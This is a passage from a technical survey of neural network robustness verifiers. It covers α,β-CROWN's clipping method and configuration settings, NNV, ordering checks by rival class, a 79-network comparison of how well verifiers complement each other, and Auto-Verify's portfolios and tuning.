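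Kaulen and colleagues describe an alternative to branch and bound for smaller networks. α-CROWN computes tight bounds on the hidden neurons and passes them to a MILP solver, which then needs fewer binary variables.

### Clip-and-Verify

In 2025, the team added Clip-and-Verify to α,β-CROWN, which speeds up updates to the limits on hidden neurons by using inequalities that the verifier has already computed. Until then, α,β-CROWN usually computed these limits once, at the start, and improved only the final bound during branch and bound, because updating every hidden neuron for every case would have taken too long.

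Its simpler method, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box. For c = 2.5 in the two-neuron network, the linear bound on class B's score is x1 + 2. A counterexample needs a score of at least 2.5, so x1 must be at least 0.5. The verifier can discard the rest of the box because the bound has already proved it safe. On the smaller box, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie in [−0.5, 2], and the upper line for each ReLU becomes h ≤ 0.8·z + 0.4. The sum is then

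h1 + h2 ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4,

which proves the property with no split at all. In the version that Zhou and colleagues recommend, the verifier splits the box first and then clips each half with the line from the original box. If it cut x1 at zero here, the left half would disappear and the right half would shrink to [0.5, 1].

Relaxed clipping always leaves a box, so it cannot use every inequality. The condition x1 + x2 ≤ 0 cuts off a corner of the square, but x1 and x2 can each still take any value from −1 to 1, so the box stays the same. Complete clipping applies the condition directly to the bounds on hidden neurons. The calculation is the same as in the β example, where the upper limit for a given β is

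|1 − β| + |2 − β|.

This function can change slope only at β = 1 and β = 2, where one of the coefficients becomes zero. Complete clipping finds the best value by examining such points, so it needs no gradient steps. The result is exact with one condition, but with several, the algorithm adjusts one β at a time and may not reach the best bound. Zhou and colleagues compared it with the commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations. Clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round and Gurobi took 2.47 seconds, with similar accuracy.

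They measured the savings on three benchmarks that α,β-CROWN solves by splitting the inputs. The lsnc benchmark concerns the stability of neural controllers, acasxu contains the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and nn4sys contains networks for computer systems. Each cell gives the number of subproblems in millions and the total time for the proved instances.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
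|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 (115 s) | 66.4 (98 s) | 5.3 (84 s) |
| acasxu | 7.2 (281 s) | 2.6 (150 s) | 1.5 (169 s) |
| nn4sys | 4.4 (1,581 s) | 2.3 (1,166 s) | 2.1 (2,846 s) |

The number of subproblems is a poor measure of running time. The largest reduction in subproblems, 96% on lsnc, shortened the run by only about a quarter. On nn4sys, complete clipping removed 7% more subproblems than relaxed clipping but took more than twice as long, because it does more work on each one. The times without clipping may come from different hardware, since Zhou and colleagues mark them as results from the 2024 competition.

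With clipping, the verifier proved one more instance on acasxu and the same number on the other benchmarks. Clipping helped more on three harder control problems with a three-day time limit. For a model of a drone moving in two dimensions, the verifier timed out without clipping, but finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. On a version with a larger region to verify, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours. The control problems involve stability properties over large regions, so the gains may not carry over to small boxes around images.

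Zhou and colleagues also tested image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons. This table gives the number of instances it proved with and without clipping and the BICCOS cuts:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With clipping | With cuts | With both | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
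| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Clipping and cuts each helped on all four benchmarks, and combining them proved the most instances on each. This is good evidence that the two techniques help with different instances. Even so, 37 cifar100-2024 instances that could be robust remained unproved.

### The four cases in sequence

As an example, a staged verifier can check the two-neuron network with an attack, then interval bounds, then linear bounds, and finally branch and bound with clipping. A dash means that an earlier stage already settled the case.

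| Stage | c = 5 | c = 3.5 | c = 2.5 | c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | unknown | unknown | unknown | violated |
| Intervals, B ≤ 4 | holds | unknown | unknown | – |
| Linear bounds, B ≤ 3 | – | holds | unknown | – |
| Clipping, B ≤ 2.4 | – | – | holds | – |

Each stage settles one case, and only c = 2.5 reaches the last stage. The attack runs on all four cases but succeeds on only one, so starting with bounds would save time on a network that is nearly always robust.

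### What a configuration file sets

The documentation for *β-CROWN* explains that a text file in the YAML format defines all the verifier's parameters. The page MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* reproduces the developers' file for the aircraft networks. These are its main lines:

```
general:
  enable_incomplete_verification: False
solver:
  batch_size: 1000
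  bound_prop_method: crown
  beta-crown:
    iteration: 10
  alpha-crown:
    iteration: 10
    share_alphas: True
bab:
  branching:
    method: naive
    input_split:
      enable: True
      enhanced_bound_prop_method: alpha-crown
      enhanced_bound_patience: 20
      enhanced_branching_method: sb
      attack_patience: 80
attack:
  pgd_order: after
  pgd_restarts: 10000
```

The file skips the separate bounding stage and goes straight to splitting the input box, which suits networks with only five inputs. The verifier bounds 1,000 boxes at a time with plain CROWN. If the instance is still unresolved after 20 seconds, it switches to α-CROWN and a more careful rule for choosing splits. After 80 seconds of splitting, it starts an attack. The setting `share_alphas` makes neurons share some slopes, which saves memory but loosens the bounds.

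Alberti added a commented version of this file to CAISAR in *Support alpha-beta-CROWN configuration files*, so users can run the verifier on these networks without working out the settings.

The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf needs a different approach, because its networks contain sines and other nonlinear functions. The Hugging Face user zhouxingshi, in *GenBaB / ml4acopf /config.yaml*, gives these settings for it:

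| Setting | Aircraft networks | ml4acopf |
|---|---|---|
| Subproblems per batch | 1,000 | 64 |
| Steps to tune α before splitting | 10 | 200 |
| Steps during branch and bound | 10 | 50 |
| Starting points for the attack | 10,000 | 100 |

The aircraft settings favour quick bounds on many small boxes, while the ml4acopf settings use more computation for each bound. A user who applied one benchmark's settings file to the other could get much worse results from the same verifier. Competition times therefore depend on the configuration as well as the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues report that the teams chose their settings before the organisers published the final test sets, which limited how closely the teams could tune them to particular instances.

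### Running α,β-CROWN from MATLAB

MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, added an interface to α,β-CROWN in release R2026a. Its *verifyNetworkRobustness* function takes an ONNX or PyTorch file, the lower and upper limits of each input, the correct class and the number of classes. The user can choose CROWN, α-CROWN or the full α,β-CROWN, or supply detailed options that correspond to the YAML settings. The function returns "verified", "violated" or "unproven".

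The developers' settings can't always be reused unchanged. In the aircraft example, MathWorks rescales the weights and inputs to match the competition's networks. It also replaces one `max` setting with `min`, because the outputs of its version of the networks have the opposite sign.

The examples for MATLAB's own network format can also mislead readers, because they use different values of ε. CROWN verifies 38 of 500 digit images with ε set to 0.1, and α-CROWN verifies 493 with ε set to 0.01, so most of the difference may come from the smaller ε. MathWorks warns that rounding errors can, in rare cases, put a network's output outside the computed bounds.

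### NNV: from samples to exact sets

NNV, Vanderbilt University's MATLAB tool, represents the possible values at each layer with star sets. A star set consists of a centre, some directions, and linear inequalities that limit how far a point can move from the centre along those directions.

According to the team's account, reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, NNV's 2025 sequence starts by running the network on a fixed number of sample inputs. This works well when counterexamples are common. For c = 1.5 in the two-neuron network, counterexamples fill about 14% of the box, so ten random samples have a 78% chance of including at least one.

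If NNV finds no counterexample among the samples, it encloses the possible outputs in a relaxed star set. Computing a neuron's exact range over a star set requires linear programming, so the relaxed method saves time by using quicker estimates for some neurons. If the enclosure is too loose, NNV tries a tighter one with zonotope pre-filtering. It uses zonotopes to estimate the neurons' ranges quickly and identify neurons that are always on or always off, then applies the slower computation only to the rest.

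The last stage is exact analysis, which splits a star set in two whenever a ReLU can be either on or off. The two-neuron network produces four sets, one for each combination of states. Together they give the true maximum of 2, so the property holds for c = 2.5. Exact analysis can also return every counterexample instead of just one. For c = 1.5, these include all inputs with both neurons on and x1 above 0.75.

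NNV's first method depends on the benchmark. It may start with exact analysis on a small network, but on a large one it may hit the time limit before reaching that stage.

For larger networks, NNV has an option based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a margin of error from samples. For example, the tool could predict a region for the outputs, run the network on 999 random inputs, and record how far each output falls outside the region. It would then widen the region by the 990th smallest of these distances, so that the output for a new random input has at least a 99% chance of lying inside it.

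This guarantee is much weaker than a proof. With c = 1.98, counterexamples make up about 0.5% of the box in the two-neuron network. It would be true that a random input is safe with 99% probability, but the network would not be robust. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. A platform that combines NNV with other verifiers should therefore not count a conformal result as "holds".

### Checking one rival class at a time

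Staging can also work around an existing verifier. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels*, treated MIPVerify, DeepZ and Neurify essentially as black boxes, changing them only to accept a single rival class. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute a range for each class's score with symbolic intervals and linear bounds.
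2. Discard every rival whose upper limit is below the correct class's lower limit.
3. Send the remaining rivals to the verifier one by one, starting with the most likely to win, and stop at the first counterexample.

The separate results combine as in DNNV's reduction. The method is sound only if the ranges are sound, because a range that is too narrow could rule out a competing class that outscores the expected one somewhere in the box.

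Wan and colleagues tested 100 images of digits on three fully connected networks, with ε from 1 to 11, apparently on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The table gives total times in seconds on the smallest network, which has 48 hidden neurons. The new times include sorting the classes.

| ε | MIPVerify alone | One class at a time | DeepZ alone | One class at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.2 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
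| 5 | 526.8 | 348.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 11 | 1,217.5 | 1,211.3 | 4.1 | 4.7 |

The method made MIPVerify 36 times as fast at ε = 1 but saved almost no time at ε = 11, where DeepZ became slower. With a larger box, the score ranges overlap more, so the first stage discards fewer rivals. DeepZ also has to recompute its intermediate results for each rival, and DNNV's reduction can require this too.

The extra work didn't change how many images MIPVerify or DeepZ proved robust, but it did for Neurify. On the smallest network at ε = 7, Neurify proved 49 images robust instead of 44, in less time. Neurify stops after a set number of refinements, and Wan and colleagues explain that sorting the classes makes it less likely to reach that limit. On the larger networks, the method often slowed Neurify, by up to 24%.

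*Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) extended the earlier work to DeepPoly and convolutional networks. Its method ranks each rival class by that class's upper limit minus the correct class's lower limit. For one image of a 7, no rivals remained at ε = 3, three remained at ε = 5 (3, 9 and 2, in that order), and seven remained at ε = 7, with 9 ranked first. The order can therefore change with ε, which a ranking based only on the original image would not reflect.

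The largest reported speed-up was 218 times, for DeepZ on a convolutional network at ε = 5. DeepZ alone took 2,362 seconds for 100 images. With the new method, sorting took 10.5 seconds and the remaining verification took 0.2 seconds, because the score ranges had already ruled out every rival class. The speed-up mainly shows that symbolic intervals were enough to verify these images and that DeepZ was unnecessarily slow for them.

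The effect of the ordering itself is clearer with Neurify, which already discards impossible rivals. Guo and colleagues report a speed-up of at most 4.55 times with that tool, and acknowledge that the method helps less when ε is large or the network is easy to attack. Most of the gain comes from avoiding the slow verifier, which is possible only when a quick bound is enough.

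## The 79-network comparison: how far verifiers complement each other

A staged tool may still fail on a hard instance that another verifier can solve. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, measured how often this happens for eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers. They conclude that no verifier is best on every instance, which their data clearly support, and that the top tools strongly complement each other. The tools do complement each other, but for a given type of network the gain from combining them is usually small, and much of it comes from software errors.

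### Measuring what another tool adds

Suppose tools A and B each have a limit of 100 seconds per instance:

| Instance | A | B | Faster tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | 50 s | 10 s |
| 2 | 20 s | timeout | 20 s |
| 3 | timeout | 30 s | 30 s |

A alone takes 10 + 20 + 100 = 130 seconds and leaves one instance unsolved. B alone takes 180 seconds and also leaves one unsolved. If both run in parallel and stop at the first answer, they solve all three in 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 seconds of elapsed time. On two processors, that is 120 seconds of processor time, still less than A alone. The saving depends on B solving instance 3. If both tools had timed out there, the parallel run would have used 260 seconds of processor time and solved only the two instances that A solves alone.

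The last column is the virtual best solver, a hypothetical tool that uses the fastest tool on each instance. It needs only 60 seconds of processor time. Nobody can run it, because that would require knowing in advance which tool will be fastest, but it sets a limit on what any method of choosing between the tools can achieve. König and colleagues don't use the term, but they count the instances that at least one verifier solved, which is the number the virtual best solver would solve.

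They also use two measures of what each tool adds to the others. Let s(V) be the number of instances that at least one verifier in the set V solves. The marginal contribution of a verifier v is

s(V) − s(V without v),

which is the number of instances that only v solves. In the example it is 1 for each tool. Now add a tool C with the same results as A. The marginal contributions of A and C are both zero, because either can replace the other, although removing both would lose instance 2.

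The Shapley value avoids this problem. It is the average number of new instances a tool solves when it is added to the set, taken over every order in which the tools can be added one at a time. If k tools solve an instance, each is equally likely to be added first among them, so each receives 1/k of a point. A and C therefore get 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6 each, and B gets 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. The values add up to 3, the number of instances solved.

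### Networks, verifiers and limits

The study uses 41 classifiers of MNIST digits and 38 of CIFAR-10 photographs. Fifty of the networks have only ReLU neurons, twelve use sigmoid, twelve use tanh, and five combine ReLU with max-pooling. Each network is paired with 100 images, which gives 7,900 instances for each value of the distance ε. The main results are for ε = 0.012, and König and colleagues repeated the experiments at eight other values between 0.004 and 0.04.

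Five of the verifiers run on CPUs: BaBSB, Marabou, Neurify, nnenum and VeriNet. Each ran through DNNV on one core of an Intel Xeon, with 3 GB of memory and an hour per instance. The other three use a GPU: β-CROWN, MN-BaB and BaDNB, a branch-and-bound tool that came third in the 2021 competition. They also had an hour per instance, on an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti with 11 GB of memory, and ran in their original code because DNNV doesn't support them. The whole study took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

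König and colleagues ran all eight verifiers with their default settings to see what a user would get without tuning. The table shows the percentage of instances that each verifier settled, by proof or counterexample, at ε = 0.012. A dash means the verifier doesn't support that type of network.

| Verifier | ReLU, MNIST | ReLU, CIFAR | Sigmoid, MNIST | Sigmoid, CIFAR | Tanh, MNIST | Tanh, CIFAR |
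|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | 14 | 12 | – | – | – | – |
| Marabou | 40 | 16 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Neurify | 35 | 37 | – | – | – | – |
| nnenum | 70 | 3 | – | – | – | – |
| VeriNet | 72 | 34 | 97 | 0 | 93 | 0 |
| BaDNB | 48 | 93 | – | – | – | – |
| β-CROWN | 90 | 73 | 51 | 90 | 53 | 83 |
| MN-BaB | 84 | 66 | 51 | 56 | 0 | 0 |

The best verifier depended on the dataset and the type of network. β-CROWN led on ReLU networks for MNIST, and BaDNB led on those for CIFAR. On sigmoid and tanh networks, VeriNet solved far more MNIST instances than any GPU tool but no CIFAR instances. On networks with max-pooling, β-CROWN solved the most MNIST instances, 128 of 400, but only MN-BaB solved any of the 100 CIFAR instances. It found 64 violations there, in 0.008 seconds on average, so these 64 instances very likely did not need a verifier.

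Violations also make up most of the other CIFAR results. The GPU verifiers together settled 2,364 of the 2,500 CIFAR instances with ReLU networks, and 2,262 of these were violations. BaDNB produced 86 proofs, β-CROWN 61 and MN-BaB 16. The CIFAR column therefore mainly compares how well the tools find counterexamples, and a user who needs proofs shouldn't choose a verifier by it.

### The gain from a second verifier

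The next table lists the number of instances each tool solved on the ReLU networks and the two measures of what each tool adds. König and colleagues calculated these measures separately for CPU and GPU tools, so "only this tool" means no other tool in the same group solved the instance.

| Verifier | MNIST: solved | Only this tool | Shapley value | CIFAR: solved | Only this tool | Shapley value |
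|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | 358 | 23 | 118 | 307 | 0 | 86 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 312 | 400 | 0 | 117 |
| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 265 | 915 | 119 | 411 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 600 | 76 | 8 | 28 |
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 618 | 841 | 31 | 330 |
| *Any CPU tool* | 1,913 | | | 972 | | |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 440 | 2,332 | 250 | 1,066 |
| β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 966 | 1,828 | 7 | 693 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 903 | 1,639 | 20 | 604 |
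| *Any GPU tool* | 2,308 | | | 2,364 | | |

On MNIST, β-CROWN solved more instances than any other tool but has a marginal contribution of zero, because BaDNB or MN-BaB also solved each of them. Its Shapley value is still the highest. BaBSB solved the fewest MNIST instances, but they include 23 that no other CPU tool solved.

The article mostly reports these measures as shares of a total, which can make a small effect look large. For example, MN-BaB's relative marginal contribution on MNIST is 0.69, but only 26 of the 2,500 instances were solved by exactly one GPU tool, and MN-BaB solved 18 of those.

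A user who already has the best tool for a dataset can solve between 1% and 6% more instances by adding all the other tools of the same type (GPU or CPU). Among the GPU tools, β-CROWN alone solved 97% of the MNIST instances that any of them solved, and BaDNB solved 99% on CIFAR. Among the CPU tools, the best one solved 94% on each dataset.

Choosing the right tool for the type of network matters more. Over both datasets, β-CROWN solved 4,075 of the 4,672 ReLU instances that any GPU tool solved, missing 597. Using β-CROWN for MNIST and BaDNB for CIFAR would have solved 4,579, a gain of 504, without running two tools on any instance. This rule was chosen with the results already known, and a user with a new kind of network would first have to try both tools on a few instances.

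König and colleagues also tested pairs of CPU verifiers in parallel with 30 minutes each, so that the total processor time stayed the same. On MNIST, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 instances, 18 more than VeriNet alone in an hour. On CIFAR, Neurify and VeriNet solved 963, 48 more than Neurify alone. The pairs are worthwhile because halving each verifier's time did little harm, but the gains are modest. The MNIST result also shows that two verifiers with high Shapley values do not necessarily complement each other well, since those values may come from solving the same instances.

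### Failures that have nothing to do with the proof

The reasons for the failures explain much of this pattern. König and colleagues separate timeouts and memory failures from miscellaneous errors, such as unsupported network structures and crashes without a clear cause.

β-CROWN failed on 253 of the MNIST instances with ReLU networks, and 251 of these failures were miscellaneous errors. Another GPU tool solved 61 of the 253. In at least 59 of those 61 cases, then, the other tool helped because β-CROWN had stopped with an error. All 1,312 of BaDNB's failures on MNIST were errors too. Among the CPU tools, Neurify accepts images only as arrays with two or four dimensions, which accounts for most of the MNIST instances it missed. On CIFAR, every CPU tool lost at least 1,400 of the 2,500 instances to miscellaneous errors. Neurify solved 915 of the 1,100 that remained, so its real weakness is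 the range of networks it can process.

The errors also distort the average times, because an instance that a tool fails on counts as a full hour if any other tool in its group solved it. β-CROWN averages 96 seconds on MNIST. Its 61 missed instances contribute 61 × 3,600 / 2,308 = 95 seconds of that, so it must have solved the rest in about a second each.

For someone who needs a verdict now, a crash is as bad as a timeout, so a second tool that can read the network is useful. But this advantage can disappear with the next software update. Some of the errors may come from DNNV. König and colleagues note that DNNV's version of VeriNet lags behind the original and that running tools directly might avoid some failures. They used DNNV anyway because it gave the CPU tools the widest support for different networks.

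Memory limits had less effect than they might seem to. All 746 of nnenum's failures on MNIST came from running out of memory. Raising the limit from 3 GB to 30 GB eliminated these failures, but nnenum then timed out on 667 instances.

Wrong verdicts could also make the verifiers look more complementary than they are. The study counts any conclusive verdict as a solved instance, and in general nobody knows the correct answers. DNNV checks counterexamples, but no one checked the proofs. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, a thesis that includes the study as a chapter, König (2025) acknowledges that even leading verifiers sometimes disagree on an instance. A tool that wrongly returned "holds" where all the others timed out would gain a point of marginal contribution. There is no sign that this happened often, but when only one tool solved an instance, there is no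 second verdict that could expose an error.

### Larger distances and the price of hardware

Marabou's results are better evidence that the methods themselves have different strengths. On MNIST, it does much worse than most of the other CPU tools at small distances but catches up with them or overtakes them as ε grows, so a ranking at one value of ε can be misleading at another. Over all nine distances, Marabou solved 784 MNIST instances with ReLU networks that no other CPU tool solved, compared with 411 for VeriNet, the next highest. On CIFAR, the contributions hardly changed with distance.

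Marabou also had the largest marginal contribution on these MNIST networks when König and colleagues compared all eight tools over the nine distances. It accounted for 44% of the instances that only one tool solved, or 61% if only proofs count. The published error counts are only for ε = 0.012, so it is unclear how many of these instances the GPU tools failed to solve because of errors at larger distances.

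In this joint comparison, König and colleagues tried to give every tool the same budget in money. They took Amazon's hourly prices, $0.0464 for a small CPU machine and $2.176 for a GPU machine, and divided the GPU tools' time limit by the ratio of 46.9, which left about 77 seconds. The ratio depends heavily on the machines chosen. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, a 2023 workshop paper by König, Bosman and colleagues on the CPU tools alone, puts the cost of a GPU machine with 32 cores at about 1.4 times that of an equivalent CPU machine. The higher ratio suits a user who rents a single small machine, and the lower one suits a user who can keep 32 cores busy with separate instances.

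The shorter limit made little difference to the best GPU tools. At ε = 0.012, β-CROWN lost only 2 of its 2,247 MNIST results, and BaDNB lost 115 of its 2,332 on CIFAR. If β-CROWN solves one of these instances, it nearly always does so quickly, so a platform could stop it after a minute or two and try something else.

### Which networks the study represents

König and colleagues collected the networks from public repositories to match what researchers normally use. Sixty of the 79 come from the repository of a single tool, ERAN, and the CIFAR list includes simplified versions of five other networks on the list, so the collection is less varied than its size suggests. All the networks classify small images, and the only property tested is robustness within a box, so the results may not apply to controllers or to the power-grid networks from the earlier sections.

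The results were different when König and colleagues applied their measures to the 2022 competition. There, neither of the other two GPU tools solved any instance that every other GPU tool missed. They attribute the difference mainly to the competition having only 17 image classifiers, compared with their 79. Preparation is at least as plausible an explanation, because competition teams see the benchmarks beforehand and can adapt their tools, which should remove many of the errors that kept β-CROWN from solving some instances in the study. On the competition's convolutional and residual networks, however, Marabou still solved 36 instances that no other complete verifier did, compared with 15 for β-CROWN.

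### Whether the result holds for current tools

Most of the eight verifiers are no longer competitive. Only two, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, entered the 2026 competition, and nnenum finished eleventh of thirteen. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools now all combine bound propagation on a graphics processor with branch and bound. This similarity makes them more likely to fail on the same problems.

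The 2026 totals limit how much the tools can add to each other. Of the 3,373 instances in the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 and Vibecheck, a new tool from Stony Brook University, solved 3,108, so both must have solved at least 2,899 of the same instances. All the other entrants together could add at most 209 to α,β-CROWN's total, or about 7%, and the real figure is probably lower because there may be instances that no tool solved. The totals don't show which instances each tool missed, but the organisers publish every tool's results file, so anyone could calculate marginal contributions and Shapley values for 2026.

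The leading tools still differ in some of their methods. PyRAT, in third place, computes its bounds with zonotopes, while NeuralSAT, in fourth, learns from conflicts as an SMT solver does. Some instances also remain hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers, trained to be easier to verify, on which α,β-CROWN ran 60,000 robustness checks with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of them, including 14% of the checks on one network. Another verifier could help if it solved some of the checks that timed out, but α,β-CROWN's results alone can't establish whether one would.

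Some tools now automate part of the choice between methods. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduces BICCOS, which generates some of α,β-CROWN's cutting planes. One version automatically turns certain techniques on or off based on the size of the network and the problem. These include cuts from a MILP solver, which help on smaller networks but are impractical on the largest ones. The automatic version proved the most instances on most of the models tested. Such a tool gives users part of the benefit of a portfolio without requiring them to install a second verifier.

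Selecting between whole verifiers requires predicting which will do best on a new instance. Researchers who verify ordinary software work on the same problem, which *MFH* (2025) defines as choosing, for a given program and specification, the verifier that returns the correct result with the least time and memory. In the two-tool example, a perfect choice would need 60 seconds of processor time instead of the 120 for running both. The prediction has to rest on measurable features of the network, the input and ε. In 2024, König and colleagues knew of no research on such features for neural networks and expected the task to be difficult. Running several tools in parallel avoids the need to predict but uses more processor time.

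## Auto-Verify and VERONA: portfolios and automated configuration

Auto-Verify is a Python package from Leiden University that runs several verifiers in parallel on the same instance and returns the first conclusive verdict. It can also choose the verifiers and tune their settings automatically, whereas König and colleagues used default settings for every tool in the 79-network comparison. *Auto-Verify* (Spek, 2023), a master's thesis supervised by several of the same researchers, describes the package and tests it on three benchmarks. Portfolios with default settings saved time on all three, but automatic tuning mostly made the results worse. This was unexpected because the same approach had already made MILP-based verifiers much faster.

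### Installing and wrapping the verifiers

Auto-Verify supports four complete verifiers: α,β-CROWN, nnenum, VeriNet and the branch-and-bound tool Oval-BaB. Spek chose them because they are open source, read ONNX and VNN-LIB, have many adjustable settings and did well in the 2022 competition. DNNV also offers a common interface, but Spek notes that it gives users no control over a verifier's parameters and lacks the recent GPU tools.

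The command `auto-verify install nnenum` installs nnenum, and similar commands install the other verification tools. Each tool has its own environment, a separate set of software packages, so two tools can use incompatible versions of the same library. According to the documentation, ADA Research Group's *Auto-Verify*, the package works only on Linux and needs the environment manager Miniconda.

A short Python class, or wrapper, connects each verifier to the common interface. To check an instance, it does the following:

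1. Convert the user's settings to the verifier's own format.
2. Build the command that starts the verifier with the network, property and time limit.
3. Run the command in the verifier's environment.
4. Read the output and return "SAT", "UNSAT", "TIMEOUT" or "ERR", along with the running time and any counterexample.

### Searching for good settings

Algorithm configuration is an automatic search for the settings that make a program fastest on a class of problems. It needs a list of parameters with their permitted values, a set of training instances and a performance measure.

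Spek compiled the parameter lists by hand, with 14 parameters for α,β-CROWN, 24 for nnenum, 25 for VeriNet and 40 for Oval-BaB. One nnenum parameter selects one of four splitting strategies, while one for α,β-CROWN can take any value between 0 and 1. The lists also include rules about combining parameters. For example, the attack type matters only if α,β-CROWN runs an attack.

A program called SMAC does the search. It tries some configurations on training instances and fits a statistical model that predicts how well others will perform. It then tries the configurations that look promising and updates the model with the results. The measure of performance is the PAR10 score, which is the average running time with each timeout counted as ten times the time limit. With a limit of 300 seconds, a timeout counts as 3,000 seconds. SMAC assigns an infinite penalty to any configuration that crashes,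 to steer the search away from similar ones.

A single configuration may not work well on every instance. When König tuned a MILP solver, one configuration was 500 times as fast as the default on one instance but timed out on another that the default could solve. A portfolio can include both configurations.

### Building and running the portfolio

Auto-Verify builds portfolios with an algorithm called Hydra, which adds one configuration at a time. Hydra scores each candidate by how much it would improve the existing portfolio. Suppose the portfolio already contains configuration A, and B and C are candidates. The costs in seconds are:

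| Instance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 3,000 | 9 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 20 | 3,000 |
| Total alone | 3,020 | 3,060 | 3,017 |
| Total together with A | – | 40 | 3,017 |

C is the best of the three on its own, but it fails on the same instance as A. Hydra adds B, which solves that instance. B's timeout on instance 2 doesn't count against it because A already solves instance 2.

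In Auto-Verify, each round of Hydra has three steps:

1. **Select a verifier.** SMAC compares the available verifiers in their default configurations.
2. **Tune it.** SMAC searches for better settings for the selected verifier.
3. **Add the result.** The new configuration joins the portfolio, and the next round scores candidates against the larger set.

The user decides how to divide the time between selection and tuning. Spek gave 10% of it to selection and 90% to tuning, or all of it to selection when building a portfolio of default configurations. Selecting first keeps each search small, but Spek acknowledges that it can miss a verifier that performs well only after tuning.

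Auto-Verify divides the processor cores equally among the verifiers in a portfolio and gives each GPU-based verifier one GPU. On Spek's machines, which had 32 cores and two GPUs, each tool in a portfolio of nnenum, α,β-CROWN and Oval-BaB would get about ten cores, and α,β-CROWN and Oval-BaB would also get one GPU each.

All members start on the same instance, and Auto-Verify moves on to the next one as soon as any of them returns "holds" or "violated". Spek describes no check for wrong verdicts.

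### Portfolios with default settings

Spek tested 2,500 MNIST instances and 3,300 CIFAR-10 instances, all with ε = 0.012 and a five-minute limit. The third benchmark, TLL Verify Bench, has 32 instances with a ten-minute limit, and its networks have a special structure that makes them easier to verify. Each individual verifier and each portfolio ran alone on a whole machine, so the portfolios had no more hardware than the individual verifiers. Hydra had 24 hours to build each portfolio. In the table, "unsolved" includes both errors and timeouts, and times are in seconds.

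| Verifier | MNIST: unsolved | Time | CIFAR: unsolved | Time | TLL: unsolved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 99 | 55,210 | 482 | 168,240 | 10 | 6,213 |
| nnenum | 141 | 59,715 | 2,701 | 814,942 | 11 | 6,822 |
| VeriNet | 370 | 146,234 | 1,237 | 394,956 | 15 | 12,715 |
| Oval-BaB | 1,199 | 369,441 | 2,072 | 631,454 | 11 | 6,865 |
| Default portfolio | 92 | 36,929 | 430 | 152,958 | 10 | 6,188 |
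| Tuned portfolio | 104 | 40,024 | 808 | 265,894 | 10 | 6,169 |

α,β-CROWN was the best single verifier on all three benchmarks. Compared with it, the default portfolio solved 7 more MNIST instances, 52 more CIFAR instances and no more TLL instances. It was 1.5 times as fast on MNIST and 1.1 times as fast on CIFAR, and took almost the same time on TLL.

Most of the time saved on MNIST came from instances that α,β-CROWN could also solve. On solved instances, α,β-CROWN took about 10.6 seconds per instance and the portfolio 3.9. nnenum finished first on 90% of the instances that the portfolio solved. A user could probably get much of the same benefit by running nnenum for a few seconds and then switching to α,β-CROWN, as in the staged tools described earlier.

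On CIFAR, nnenum stopped with an error on 82% of the instances and solved only 599 on its own, but it finished first on about 560 of the instances that the portfolio solved. A tool that can't read most of a benchmark can still save time on the rest if its crashes don't stop the other tools.

None of the portfolios included VeriNet. Spek concludes that it adds little to the other three, but the limited number of GPUs may also be a reason. VeriNet can use a GPU, the machines had only two, and no portfolio contained more than two GPU-based members.

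### Portfolios with tuned settings

The tuned portfolio did worse than the default on MNIST and much worse on CIFAR, where it left nearly twice as many instances unsolved. On TLL it saved 19 seconds out of more than 6,000, which is too little to mean much.

Spek blames long running times, differences between instances and crashes. With its default settings, α,β-CROWN needs about 15 hours to run through the MNIST benchmark once and 47 hours for CIFAR, but Hydra had only 24 hours to compare many configurations. SMAC therefore had to evaluate most of them on a small sample of instances, which may not have represented the rest.

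Crashes wasted part of that time. The verifiers' documentation doesn't fully define which settings are valid, and some settings work only with certain networks. When Spek ran random configurations of α,β-CROWN on random MNIST instances, 30% of the runs ended in an error. On CIFAR, Spek recorded errors for the tuned portfolio on 24.5% of the instances, which accounts for practically all of its 808 failures. (Spek does not explain how to classify a failure when one member crashes and another times out.)

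### Tuning a MILP solver

Auto-Verify builds on a 2022 study that later became a chapter of König's thesis. The study tuned Gurobi, the MILP solver inside two verifiers, MIPVerify and Venus. Venus uses dependencies between neurons to shorten its search. Both verifiers normally run Gurobi with its default settings, but König used Hydra and SMAC to tune 62 of its parameters, limiting each configuration to one core.

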